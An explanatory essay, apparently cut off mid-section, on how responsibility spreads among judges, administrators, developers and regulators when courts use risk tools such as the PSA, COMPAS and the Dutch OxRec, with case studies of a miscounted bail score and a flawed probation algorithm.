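# Diffusion of responsibility in judicial AI: judges, court administrators, developers and regulators

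## What responsibility a judge carries, and where an algorithm enters the decision

Judicial AI is software that gives a judge a score, recommendation, summary or draft for a decision. Most research on it concerns risk assessments, which use a person's record to estimate how likely they are to miss a court date or be arrested again. American courts use these assessments mainly to help decide who waits for trial at home and who waits in jail, and some judges and parole boards use them later in a case. One such tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), is used statewide in Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah. *Implementing the PSA*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the programme that supports the tool's users, lists well over a hundred counties and cities elsewhere. Newer software summarises case files and drafts text.

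The law treats the tool's output as advice. California Courts' *The Public Safety Assessment*, a public information sheet, states that a judge always makes the final decision. But before the judge sees any advice, other people have decided what the tool counts, what the court does with the result and who enters the facts. When a decision goes wrong, responsibility can be spread across so many people that nobody bears it.

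### A bail hearing in San Francisco

On July 11, 2017, Judge Sharon Reardon had to decide whether to release Lamonte Mims, a 19-year-old whom police had arrested a week earlier for gun possession and parole violations. She had a Public Safety Assessment (PSA) result and a recommendation to release him under supervision. She followed the recommendation and ordered "assertive case management", which requires regular check-ins, according to KPBS's *Did A Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute To This San Francisco Man's Murder?* (2017). Five days later, Mims and a companion robbed Edward French, a 71-year-old photographer, at the Twin Peaks viewpoint, and the companion shot him dead. A jury later convicted both of first-degree murder. They were sentenced to life without parole, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Fantasy Decuir and Lamonte Mims Sentenced to Life*.

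The score was wrong because staff had miscounted Mims's days in custody. ABC7 News reported that the form listed him as never having served a sentence, although he had spent three months in jail. The head of the staff's organisation later wrote to the judges that a correct assessment would not have led to a recommendation of release.

Many people besides the judge were involved in that hearing. Police had chosen the charges at booking. Such charges can matter even without a conviction, and Lum, Boudin and Price (2020) set out to measure their effect on the PSA in *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*. Analysts at the San Francisco Pretrial Diversion Project, a nonprofit hired by the Sheriff's Office, filled in the form. The courts, the Sheriff and the District Attorney had together written the policy that turns scores into recommendations (Skog and Lacoe, 2021, *Validation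 of the PSA in San Francisco*). The foundation of the Texas billionaire John Arnold had built the tool and gave it away. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer saw the same score as the judge, and French's sister said that nobody opposed the release. Later, in October 2019, the state legislature passed a law requiring every county to check its tool's accuracy on local cases.

Every arrangement like this involves a judge, a developer, a court administrator and a regulator. The developer is the company, foundation, university or agency that builds the tool (the "provider" in the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI). The court administrator, or "deployer" in the Act, chooses, buys, configures and runs the tool. The regulator sets or enforces the rules. In San Francisco, the court, the Sheriff and a contractor shared the administrator's job, and the office prosecuting Mims had helped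 write the policy behind the recommendation to release him.

### Why the judge answers for the decision

Judges are responsible for their rulings partly because nobody may dictate them, which leaves judges nobody to pass the blame to. In *AI, Judges and Judgement*, Buckland draws on his time as a part-time criminal judge in England. He writes that judges in systems under the rule of law are independent of the other arms of the state and of one another, and that their decisions are "theirs and theirs alone". A judge may hear experts, probation officers and colleagues, and read a score, but may not hand the ruling over to any of them.

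The duty to give reasons makes a judge's responsibility for a decision visible. Reasons let the parties see which facts counted and let a higher court check the law and the logic on appeal. The duty is uneven in bail decisions. The federal Bail Reform Act of 1984, for instance, requires written reasons when a judge detains someone before trial, while a judge may explain a routine release in a sentence or two from the bench.

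A judge can show in a sentence or two whose decision it was. *AI in the court* (O'Brien and Kang, 2018) describes a hearing in Cleveland for Hercules Shepherd, an 18-year-old arrested with a small bag of cocaine. Judge Jimmy Jackson looked at Shepherd's scores, which were two out of six for new crime and one out of six for missing court. The public defender argued that another month in jail, and expulsion from school, would have wider consequences for Shepherd. Jackson released him without requiring money and told him that his chance to turn things around "starts right now". The scores also favored release, and the defender thought they had helped, but Jackson's remark addressed a fact that PSA forms don't include.

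The prospect of an appeal can also lead a judge to follow the score. Eric Siddall, a Los Angeles prosecutor, told KPBS that judges find the tool hard to contradict because it is "couched in science" and they do not want a higher court to overturn them. Siddall's county did not use the PSA at the time, so this is an informed guess about other people's motives. It is plausible, though, because a judge can cite the score to defend a decision that follows it and has more to explain when departing from it.

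A bail ruling is essentially a prediction about what a defendant will do, as the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* puts it, and only mistaken releases come to light. If a released defendant kills someone, the public learns of it. The same article describes Keith White, who could not pay bail of $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before trial. Nobody can show that detaining him was an error, because nobody can observe what he would have done at home.

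### Five senses of "responsible"

After French's death, his sister said the judge was as responsible as the killers, his partner said the judge had to be held accountable, and the nonprofit's chief executive promised to retrain her staff. These responses reflect different senses of responsibility.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding sense. A person bears it if their actions contributed to the outcome, so everyone in the list above qualifies, including whoever miscounted the days. Moral responsibility requires more. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, by the philosopher Trystan Goetze on the Blog of the APA, gives the standard view that a person deserves blame only if they controlled what they did and were in a position to know what they were doing. Reardon had control, because she could have refused. Whether she was in a position to know is harder to say. The score misled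 her, but every defendant's file should also contain the criminal record the staff had worked from.

Answerability is the duty, and the ability, to give one's own reasons for a decision. Someone can be answerable without being to blame, as when a judge makes an excusable mistake but still owes an account of it. San Francisco's court declined to discuss either the case or the tool. The duty to prevent harm concerns future conduct. Goetze compares it to what we expect of parents, who may not be to blame for a child's behaviour but should still explain it, apologise and make a repeat less likely. Retraining the staff falls under this duty. The duty also applies to the District Attorney's office, whose spokesman said after the killing that the calculations had been inaccurate "on many occasions", which raises the question of what the office had done about it.

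Liability is legal exposure to damages or other sanctions, and it need not coincide with any of the other kinds of responsibility. *Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022), a study of decision software in hospitals, gives the example of pet owners, who may have to pay for damage they could neither control nor foresee. Someone can also be plainly at fault while the law gives the victim no claim against them.

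### Scores, recommendations and drafts

What a judge is responsible for depends on what the software provides. A score gives the judge a prediction, a recommendation adds a proposed action, and a draft provides wording the judge can adopt as the court's own.

The PSA shows how simple a score can be. Its developers started from 960 candidate factors and the cases of 746,525 released defendants, according to Utah Courts' *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, and kept nine. These are age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, earlier misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates within the past two years, older missed dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. Different subsets feed three predictions: failure to appear, new arrest, and new violent arrest. The weights seem to come from a logistic regression,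 a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, with the results rounded to whole numbers, report Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI advice to judges. Anyone can do the sum by hand. For new arrests, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives these points:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | 2 |
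| Another charge pending at arrest | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | 1 (one or two) or 2 (three or more) |
| Missed court date in past two years | 1 (one) or 2 (two or more) |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 |

The total converts to a scale from 1 to 6: no points give a 1, 1–2 points a 2, 3–4 a 3, 5–6 a 4, 7–8 a 5, and 9–13 a 6. A hypothetical defendant aged 19 with one felony conviction and nothing else on file has three points and scores 3. If he has also served a sentence, he has five points and scores 4. In the national data behind the tool, 78% of people who scored 3 were not arrested again before trial, compared with 68% of those who scored 4, according to slides in the Center for Effective Public Policy's *Smart Justice* (2025). The answer to the question that the San Francisco staff got wrong changes any score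 below 6 by one step and doesn't affect the other two predictions.

COMPAS, a commercial product from Northpointe (now Equivant), ranks people on a scale from 1 to 10. Courts have also used it at sentencing, which led to the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*. According to the company's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), a person with a score of 4 looks less risky than 60% of a comparison group and riskier than 30% of it. Scores of 1 to 4 typically count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Each agency picks its own comparison group, such as people in prison or on probation, so identical answers can produce different scores in different places. A judge who hears "medium risk" learns how the defendant ranks within a group, but still needs to know which group was used. The pretrial version is based on data from 2,831 felony defendants in one Michigan county, according to Stanford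 Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019). Equivant publishes little about the formula, though researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum.

A risk score does not tell a judge what to do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish the tool's prediction, Ŷ = f(X), from the judge's decision, D, where X is the recorded facts. The judge also sees things that no form records, such as remorse, and may be swayed by things that should not matter, such as fatigue. To get from Ŷ to D, someone has to decide how much risk is too much, and no dataset can settle that. In Skog and Lacoe's example, one county might never recommend release for people with more than a 45% chance of arrest, while another might recommend close supervision for those just above that threshold.

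A local policy document turns the PSA's scores into a recommendation. San Francisco's assigned one of three levels of supervision, or "Release Not Recommended", to each pair of scores, and it overrode the scores for certain charges. In September 2017, two months after French's death, the county added possession of a firearm by a prohibited person to the charges that automatically produce "Release Not Recommended", but the PSA's scoring did not change. Skog and Lacoe record the addition without giving a reason for it.

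The developer's advice moved in the opposite direction. Since 2018 it has told courts to use a matrix that only matches scores to conditions of release. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* now advises them to leave out detention and money bail, and even to avoid red and orange shading, which can alarm decision makers needlessly. San Francisco still had its older policy in 2021. Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, by contrast, assigns release levels even to some people with the top score for new arrests. Reporters who wrote that Reardon had followed the PSA's recommendation therefore confused the score with the county's policy for acting on it. The foundation could fairly reply that its tool recommends nothing, and the county could fairly reply that it had relied on a validated score.

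Algorithms that draft rulings raise a different worry from those that only produce a score. A judge given only a score must still write out the reasons for the decision, and a weak reason may become apparent in the writing. A draft ruling already contains reasons, so the judge can sign it without testing them, and the document may look the same as if the judge had tested and adopted each one.

### Many hands, diffusion and gaps

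In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials, used the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for an outcome to which many contributed. Mims's release is a clear court example. It depended on an analyst's slip, a policy that tied release to the resulting score, and a judge who followed that policy.

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when several parties share responsibility, so that each bears or feels less of it. The idea comes from social psychology research on bystanders. In a 1968 study by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students listened over an intercom while another student seemed to have a seizure. Of those who believed they alone could hear it, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. A courtroom can resemble the larger group. The judge,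 prosecutor and defence lawyer all saw Mims's score, and each could have assumed that someone else had checked it. This is conjecture about what they thought, and the defence lawyer had no reason to challenge a score that favoured the client.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking for evidence against it, can produce the same silence in a person sitting alone. Bernard Harcourt, a law professor at Columbia, told O'Brien and Kang that people given specific guidelines tend to follow them in place of their own judgment. San Francisco judges released 70% of the people whom the policy recommended for release and detained 73% of those it did not. This agreement does not by itself prove automation bias, because some of it must come from judges reading the same record and reaching the same view. Cases where the score and the file conflict, as they did for Mims,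 are more informative.

A responsibility gap occurs when someone ought to answer for a harm but nobody fittingly can. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn, whose behavior their makers and users can no longer predict or fully control. The PSA is a poor fit because its points are fixed and public. A closer example is the random forest used by Pennsylvania's parole board, which has combined the results of many decision trees generated from data. Suppose a court used such a model and it rated a harmless defendant as dangerous. The inputs were correct, the developer had tested the model properly, the administrator had installed it as instructed, and the judge had no way to see the flaw. The defendant spends months in jail and has a real grievance, but each party can truthfully say that it lacked the control or knowledge that blame requires.

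Philosophers dispute whether gaps of this kind exist. Diffusion is more common than a gap, and it leaves too many candidates for responsibility rather than none. Bleher and Braun argue that gaps result from unmanaged diffusion, but that diffusion can also prompt a fairer division of duties. On either view, the Mims case is not a gap, because an identifiable organisation made the mistake and admitted it, and a judge with the power to refuse signed the order.

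## Tracing who made each choice before the judge sees the advice

The mistake in Lamonte Mims's score came to light because a man died and people went back to the form. A mistake that runs through every score is harder to notice, because no single case stands out. Finding it means going back through the choices behind the advice one at a time. Seven questions cover most tools:

1. What does the tool predict?
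2. Whose data did the developer use?
3. Which variables count, and how much?
4. Where do the cut-offs between low, medium and high risk lie?
5. How does the result appear in the document the judge reads?
6. Who checks the tool and its results?
7. Who can stop it?

Whoever traces the choices should also find out who made each one, who else could have corrected it, and what the judge learned about it. A judge can hardly be held responsible for relying on a choice that nobody disclosed.

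The Dutch tool OxRec (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool) is a good worked example because government inspectors have read its code. Three organisations run probation in the Netherlands: Reclassering Nederland, a branch of the Salvation Army, and Stichting Verslavingsreclassering GGZ, which works with people who have addictions. They advise prosecutors and judges on suspects and convicted people, and from 2018 their staff had to complete OxRec each time they gave this advice. In 2023 and 2024 they completed it more than 43,500 times a year. On 12 February 2026 the government published the Inspectorate of Justice and Security's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) ("Risky use of algorithms"). It found that the software had never calculated a risk as its designers intended. The probation organisations stopped using OxRec the same day.

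### What OxRec predicts, and from whose data

Seena Fazel and colleagues at the University of Oxford published the tool in 2016 to estimate whether people leaving prison would reoffend. Staff at the Dutch organisations filled it in for prisoners, but also for convicted people who had not gone to prison and for suspects awaiting judgment. Estimating a suspect's "risk of reoffending" assumes that the suspect committed an offence the court has not yet found proved.

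Researchers derived the formula from the records of 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. They used a statistical method called Cox regression to give each answer on the form a weight. The software adds up a person's weights and converts the total into a probability.

Before the launch, the probation organisations asked the developers to test the tool on 15,401 Dutch cases from 2011 and 2012. It did worse than in Sweden. In random pairs of one person who reoffended and one who did not, the reoffender had the higher score about 75% of the time in the Swedish data and about 68% in the Dutch data, where chance would give 50%. The tool also greatly overestimated the risk of Dutch offenders, so the developers scaled everyone's prediction down by the same factor. Scaling corrects the average but does not change the ranking of offenders or the Swedish weights.

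In an email that appears in NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026), Fazel wrote that it was wrong to say the tool relied on old Swedish data, because his team had revised and adapted it for the Netherlands. Both sides have a point, since the general level of the predictions is based on Dutch data, but the weight given to, say, drug use relative to age still comes from Swedish data. The organisations could have asked for new weights but did not, either when they commissioned the test or later, once they had their own records from 2018 onwards.

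Judges could have learned this, since the developers had published both the formula and the Dutch test, but a judge with a full caseload had little reason to look them up.

### Which variables count

The Dutch version has thirteen questions, covering sex, age, time in detention, whether the current offence was violent, earlier violent offences, marital status, education, work, income, neighbourhood, alcohol, drugs and mental health problems. The Oxford original had two more, on migration background and severe mental illness, and the way these were removed affected everyone's score.

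The organisations dropped migration background because the Dutch constitution forbids discrimination, but nobody recalculated the other weights without it. Instead, every person received 30.75% of the weight for a migrant, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background. The organisations also dropped severe mental illness, such as psychosis, because the Dutch test data did not include it. The calculation therefore scored everybody as a person without such an illness, and probation officers could not enter one. The inspectors accept these shortcuts for estimating the average risk of a group, but not for judging individuals.

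Fazel replied that the missing illness question could hardly matter because at most 3% of comparable groups have such a condition. At 43,500 assessments a year, 3% would be about 1,300 people. The omission always lowers the estimate for those people, so an average across everyone assessed understates the effect on them.

For eleven of the thirteen questions, the Dutch definition also differed from the definition used for the Swedish weights. In the original, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch staff could also count volunteering or looking after children. The developers suggested that such changes might have contributed to the weaker Dutch results.

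The neighbourhood score caused the only public controversy about OxRec before the inspection. Officers entered a postcode, and the software turned it into a score using official social and economic statistics. In June 2020 Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, warned that this could amount to ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain neighbourhoods. The minister, Sander Dekker, rejected the criticism in written answers to a member of parliament, *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP) aan de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (Van Nispen and Dekker, 2020). He argued that the score reflected economic status rather than ethnicity, and that it made the predictions more reliable.

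The probation organisations gave a different defence. In an article with Fazel, two of their authors put the average effect of the neighbourhood score at 0 to 2% and called it minimal. The minister's reason for keeping the score was accuracy, but a variable that barely changes the result cannot add much accuracy.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards neighbourhood and income level as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. An agency that wants to use them must show, among other things, that they substantially improve the tool, that no reasonable alternative exists, and that the benefits outweigh the harm. The inspectors found that the organisations had shown none of this. The organisations also had not tried to measure discrimination in the five years after Van Dijck's warning. Jessica Westerik, director of Reclassering Nederland, said in response that her service had taken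 the warning "very seriously" and that there was enough evidence at the time to treat neighbourhood and income as relevant, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026).

These questions might have come up earlier in an impact assessment, which European data protection law requires before an organisation uses personal data to profile people in this way. The organisations had done one for their advisory work as a whole, but it contained nothing about algorithms. Two of the three also left the risk assessments out of their privacy statements.

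### The errors in the software

The most serious mistake was that the software swapped OxRec's two formulas, using the one for people who had been in prison on those who had not, and vice versa. This lowered the estimates for prisoners and raised them for everyone else. The software also counted people who had spent less than six months in detention as never detained. The two errors cancelled out for this group, so the software used the correct formula for them.

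In a third error, the programmers entered the weight for drug misuse in the formula for general reoffending as 0.512 instead of 0.571. The weights in a Cox regression work as exponents, so drug misuse raised the predicted rate of reoffending by 67% instead of 77%. For a drug user with a correct risk of 40%, this error alone lowers the predicted risk by about two percentage points.

The inspectors traced all three errors to the 2018 launch by reading the code, its version history and the design documents. Fazel stressed that the mistakes arose in the local system and that the original developers "were not involved in this". That is right for the swap and the drug weight, but less convincing for the omitted variables, because the developers supplied the 30.75% figure and ran the Dutch test without the question on severe illness.

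Parliament had come close to finding the problem in 2020, when MP Michiel van Nispen asked how far the probation service could see into the source code. Dekker replied that the service understood the algorithm and that the developers had published their method in peer-reviewed articles. The articles were correct, but the software did not match them. Anyone who compared the two that summer could have found the wrong drug weight.

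To see how much the errors mattered, the inspectors calculated the risk for every possible set of answers, more than 2.9 million combinations, once with the intended formula and once with the probation software. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* gives these results:

| | Any new offence | New violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations with too low an estimate | 75% | 58% |
| Average error where too low | 4.9 points | 1 point |
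| Average error where too high | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Combinations in too low a risk category | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Combinations in too high a risk category | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The two figures for the wrong category of general risk add up to about 21%, a number that was widely reported. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), rounded it up to about a quarter of recommendations. DutchNews.nl reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time". The calculation supports neither claim, because it gives every combination of answers equal weight, however rare, so 21% of combinations may be a much larger or smaller share of real people. It also compares the software with the intended formula, not with what people went on to do.

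Even the direction of the errors is less certain than it looks. The swap lowered the estimated risk for people with six months or more in detention, and three of the four possible answers about time in detention cover that group. That may be why three-quarters of the combinations came out too low. Suspects who have never been in prison fit only the fourth answer, and the swap raised their estimates. If they made up a large part of the real caseload, overestimates would have been more common than the table suggests.

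Fazel ran his own simulation of 100,000 people, found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1%, and concluded that the Inspectorate had overstated the effect. His figure is close to the Inspectorate's own for violent offences but far below its figures for offences in general. If he let overestimates offset underestimates, his average would hide large errors for individuals, which sometimes exceeded 15 points in the Inspectorate's calculation. Rerunning the formula on real cases would settle the disagreement, but neither side has published such a rerun.

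### From a percentage to a word

The developers set the cut-offs. The risk of any new offence within two years counts as low if it is below 30%, medium from 30% to 49%, and high at 50% or more. For violent offences, medium starts at 10% and high at 30%.

An invented printout in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* gives a person a 25% risk of any new offence within one year and a 36% risk within two. It labels the person "medium" because the category is based on the two-year figure. Under the same cut-offs, the one-year figure would have put this person in the "low" category.

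The same word can also mean different levels of risk in one probation report. For men whom the police suspect of sexual offences, staff also use a points scale called STATIC-99R, on which "high" begins at a risk of 19.6%. The Dutch software shows its results without percentages, so a judge could see a 20% risk on STATIC-99R described as "high" and a 36% risk on the other tool described as "medium". Cut-offs matter even more where the law attaches a consequence to them. In Kentucky, a 2011 statute made release without money bail the default below a certain risk level.

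Judges learned that the probation service had used OxRec because every advisory report included the percentages and the category. The suspect also received a copy of the report. The inspectors credit the organisations with being open about this. They found 97 published judgments that refer to OxRec, all of them about general reoffending. These judgments give the category, but only a few also give the percentage. Since Dutch courts publish only a selection of their rulings, the total number of references must be higher.

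Nobody knew the formulas had been swapped, so the reports could not include a warning for judges. Questions in court would probably not have exposed the problem either, because the software did not show probation officers the weights. If a judge had asked why a suspect scored "medium", the officer could not have said which answers had contributed most.

### What the probation officer could check

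The officer is meant to be the main safeguard. The Salvation Army's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, states that there is always meaningful human intervention and that "the professional always makes the final choice". The officer first gathers information on nine areas of a person's life, including housing, money, friends and attitude, and uses OxRec last, as a "mirror" for the officer's own view. The organisations cite research in which professionals who combined their judgment with such an instrument did better than those who relied on judgment alone.

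The entry is accurate about who makes the final choice. Officers' final judgments differed from OxRec in 22% of cases in 2023 and 2024, so they could depart from it. They agreed with it in the other 78%, but as with the San Francisco judges, agreement alone does not prove that OxRec influenced them.

Other evidence suggests that OxRec influenced staff's judgment rather than only reflecting it. Staff heard in a training podcast that their own judgment was as reliable as flipping a coin. The same passage advised them to use both their judgment and the tool. But it also described a case in which OxRec indicates a low risk and the officer thinks medium, and suggested that the officer check whether the score was only a point or two below the cutoff for medium before adjusting their judgment. The coin comparison made OxRec look better than the evidence supported. In the Dutch test, before any software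 errors, the tool ranked about 68 pairs in 100 correctly.

The software also encouraged officers to follow OxRec. It automatically copied OxRec's percentage and category into the report, and asked for the officer's final judgment immediately after showing the result. Officers who disagreed had to give reasons. Some of the five officers whom the inspectors interviewed said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment, that it left them with less to think through and justify, and that it could be decisive in doubtful cases. Others said that they still had to justify their conclusion in full and could certainly depart from the tool. Five interviews are too few to show how common either attitude was. A broader 2021 study by the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam found that OxRec and the criminal record had the most influence on officers' final judgment of general risk, although OxRec was not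 decisive. It also found that OxRec was the strongest single factor in their judgment of violent risk.

This research also bears on the Salvation Army's statement in the register that a study commissioned by the probation service showed staff using the tool as intended. Officers may well have followed the procedure, but doing so could not have revealed the swapped formulas. They see one case at a time, could not see the weights, and often never hear whether a client reoffends. An officer who sensed that the estimates for prisoners were too low had nothing to test that suspicion against, and a podcast had advised against trusting such suspicions.

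### Who could have stopped it

The boards of the three organisations decided jointly on the use of OxRec, but no single person or committee below them was responsible for the tool. Knowledge of it was spread across the organisations, advice on maintaining it was ad hoc, and nobody tested its accuracy again after the launch. The inspectors also judged the software tests too weak to catch the errors. The Inspectorate began supervising algorithms in 2025, and its first investigation was into probation.

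OxRec stayed in use for about seven months after the inspectors alerted the boards in July 2025. The ministry heard around the same time. The organisations repaired the swapped formulas that autumn, but kept using the tool until 12 February 2026. At the usual rate, that makes roughly 25,000 further assessments, some of them with the swap still in place. A member of parliament asked why nobody had stopped it sooner. In Struijs and Van Bruggen (2026), *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*, the state secretary for justice answered that a pause affected the daily work of many officers and that new working arrangements took time. The organisations had also warned the inspectors that a pause would be very harmful to their operations, even though officers were free to disregard the tool.

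The courts had a say in the timing of the pause. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), an internal note the ministry later released, the probation services coordinated the pause with the bodies that commission their advice: the prosecution service, the judiciary and the prison service.

It is still unsettled who will supervise OxRec. The Inspectorate considers it a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, which would place strict duties on the probation organisations, most of them from August 2030. The organisations replied that OxRec is not AI because it does not keep learning. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, point out that the Act does not require AI to keep learning, but think a narrower reading could still exclude classical statistics like OxRec's. They expect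 that the EU's Court of Justice will have to decide. A draft Dutch law would make the Data Protection Authority the supervisor for high-risk systems.

The table sets out the main parties' shares.

| Party | Part in OxRec | What it could have corrected | Response or present role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford researchers | Built the formula, set the cut-offs, tested and rescaled it on Dutch data | The Swedish weights and the handling of the omitted variables | Say the errors arose in local software and had little effect |
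| Three probation organisations | Chose whom to use it on, ran the software, trained staff | The code, the definitions, the training and the missing privacy assessment | Paused the tool and accepted all recommendations |
| Ministry of Justice and Security | Defended the tool in parliament in 2020 | Could have asked for a check of the code and the neighbourhood score | Regrets the errors and supports a restart after repairs |
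| Inspectorate | Read the code and reported the errors | Could have looked earlier, but only began supervising algorithms in 2025 | Wants a progress report every six months |
| Data Protection Authority | Oversees privacy law and issued guidance on human intervention | Could have asked for the missing privacy assessment | Proposed supervisor under the AI Act |
| Judges | Read the result and made the decision | Could question the advice, but had no view of the code | The judiciary was party to planning the pause |

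The organisations appear to carry the largest share of the responsibility, because they could have corrected almost every fault and had the records to do it. Each of the others had some reason to think somebody else was checking. The minister pointed to the published science, the scientists had no part in the software, and the judges received a report from a trained professional.

### Past cases and the present position

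Nobody has established whether any court decision would have been different. The inspectors did not examine how much OxRec influenced the advice or how judges weighed that advice. Westerik said she could not rule out that people had left prison too early or received longer sentences, but thought this very unlikely.

The government went further and said that the question could not be answered. In its letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid expressed regret about the wrong categories but argued that probation advice always rests on a human judgment, and that nobody can reconstruct that judgment afterwards. The ministry thus used the officer's involvement, which was supposed to protect people from errors in the tool, as the reason for not tracing the effects of those errors.

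The argument is sound to a point, since no calculation can show what an officer would have written after seeing a different number. But a smaller inquiry looks feasible. The inspectors noted that the organisations had collected data since 2018 that could have been used to retrain the tool. If each person's answers are still on file, staff could run them through the correct formula and list everyone whose category changes. They could start with people still in prison whose officer had agreed with a category that was too high. This would still not account for severe mental illness, because the form had no question about it. When a member of parliament asked whether the government would investigate the consequences, the state secretary announced no such review.

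In Coenradie and Van Bruggen (2026), *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris*, the State Secretary also answered that the government knew of no one who had demonstrably received a harsher sentence because of an algorithm's estimate. Such a case would be very hard to find without searching the files, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none exists.

For now, officers write their advice without OxRec and have a colleague review it. The organisations have commissioned the missing privacy assessment and are investigating whether the neighbourhood and income questions discriminate. The state secretary has said they will remove a variable only if it leads to unjustified unequal treatment, and she accepts that leaving out such factors can make estimates less realistic. The Algorithm Register lists OxRec as "in development", with a new test on Dutch data under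 way. The ministry wants the tool back once all the improvements are in place, because it expects more consistent and efficient advice. It requires a full check of the software before the restart and has promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026. In its letter, the ministry also argues for getting this right because officers who work with OxRec should not have to answer for its use.

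## How far a judge may rely on advice that seems more expert

The Dutch podcast that compared officers' judgment to flipping a coin contained the seed of a serious argument. If a tool predicts better than the person using it, that person seems to have no good reason to prefer their own view. For judges, the argument collides with the duty to give reasons:

1. The tool predicts reoffending better than the judge does.
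2. A person who knows that a source is more reliable should adopt its answer.
3. A judge who adopts the tool's answer has no reasons of their own for it.
4. A judge owes the defendant reasons of their own.

If all four claims hold, a judge must choose between being as accurate as possible and being fully answerable. But each claim needs qualifying, and the qualifications largely determine how much a judge may leave to the tool.

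### How well risk tools predict

Researchers usually measure a risk tool by its AUC, or "area under the curve", which is the measure behind the OxRec figures. The curve plots the share of reoffenders the tool flags against the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen reoffender a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, counting ties as half. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

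Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2021 review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, which found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Another review, of nine tools used at sentencing, found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. Including smaller studies widened the range to between 0.42, which is worse than chance, and 0.82. If one person has the predicted outcome and another does not, a typical tool therefore scores the first as higher risk about two times in three.

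Suppose that 200 of 1,000 defendants would reoffend if released, and that a tool flags 60% of those 200 and wrongly flags 30% of the other 800.

| | Would reoffend | Would not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 240 | 360 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 560 | 640 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A third of the flagged people would reoffend, compared with one in eight of the rest, so the flag carries information even though most of the people it flags would not reoffend. If the flag were the tool's only output, its AUC would be 0.65, within the range for real pretrial tools. The tool is right about 680 of the 1,000 people, while a prediction that nobody would reoffend would be right about 800. This is why researchers prefer the AUC to the percentage of correct predictions.

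The AUC measures how well a tool ranks people by risk, but a tool can rank them fairly well and still get the level of risk wrong, as OxRec did when its developers first tried it on Dutch cases. A judge who reads "30%" needs to know whether about 30 in 100 such people reoffend, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few studies measure this.

A modestly accurate algorithm would be good enough if judges did worse. The best-known evidence that they do is a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* (Winter, 2022) uses it to argue that AI need only beat human judges, not be perfect. Kleinberg's team trained an algorithm on data from 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and tested it on more than 100,000 other cases. In simulations, following the algorithm either cut missed court dates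 and rearrests by 14.4% to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by 18.5% to 41.9% with no rise in crime. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks judges do worse because they give the current charge too much weight, which leads them to underestimate the risk when the charge is minor and overestimate it when the charge is serious.

These numbers are impressive, but they come from a research model that was more complex than the point scales most courts use, and the researchers had to estimate what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the wider evidence comparing tools with people as mixed. A court that wants to rely on a tool because it seems better than a judge should have evidence of how that tool performs on the court's own defendants.

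### What a prediction leaves open

A judge who accepts every number in the table must still decide whether detention is justified, and people who agree on the numbers could disagree about that. Detaining all 360 flagged people would prevent 120 of them from reoffending, but the other 240 would not have reoffended anyway. Some people would accept two needless detentions to prevent one offence. Others would first want to know whether the offences were robberies or shoplifting, and some would object whatever the offence. A higher cut-off would flag fewer harmless people but miss more reoffenders, so it would not settle the disagreement. At sentencing, the judge must also consider what the offender deserves, which a prediction of future conduct does not address.

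The case for deferring to a better predictor covers only the prediction. A judge who says "the tool rated him high risk, so I detained him" has left out the premise that this much risk justifies detention. In San Francisco, that premise came from the local release policy.

### Whether an authority's word replaces one's own reasons

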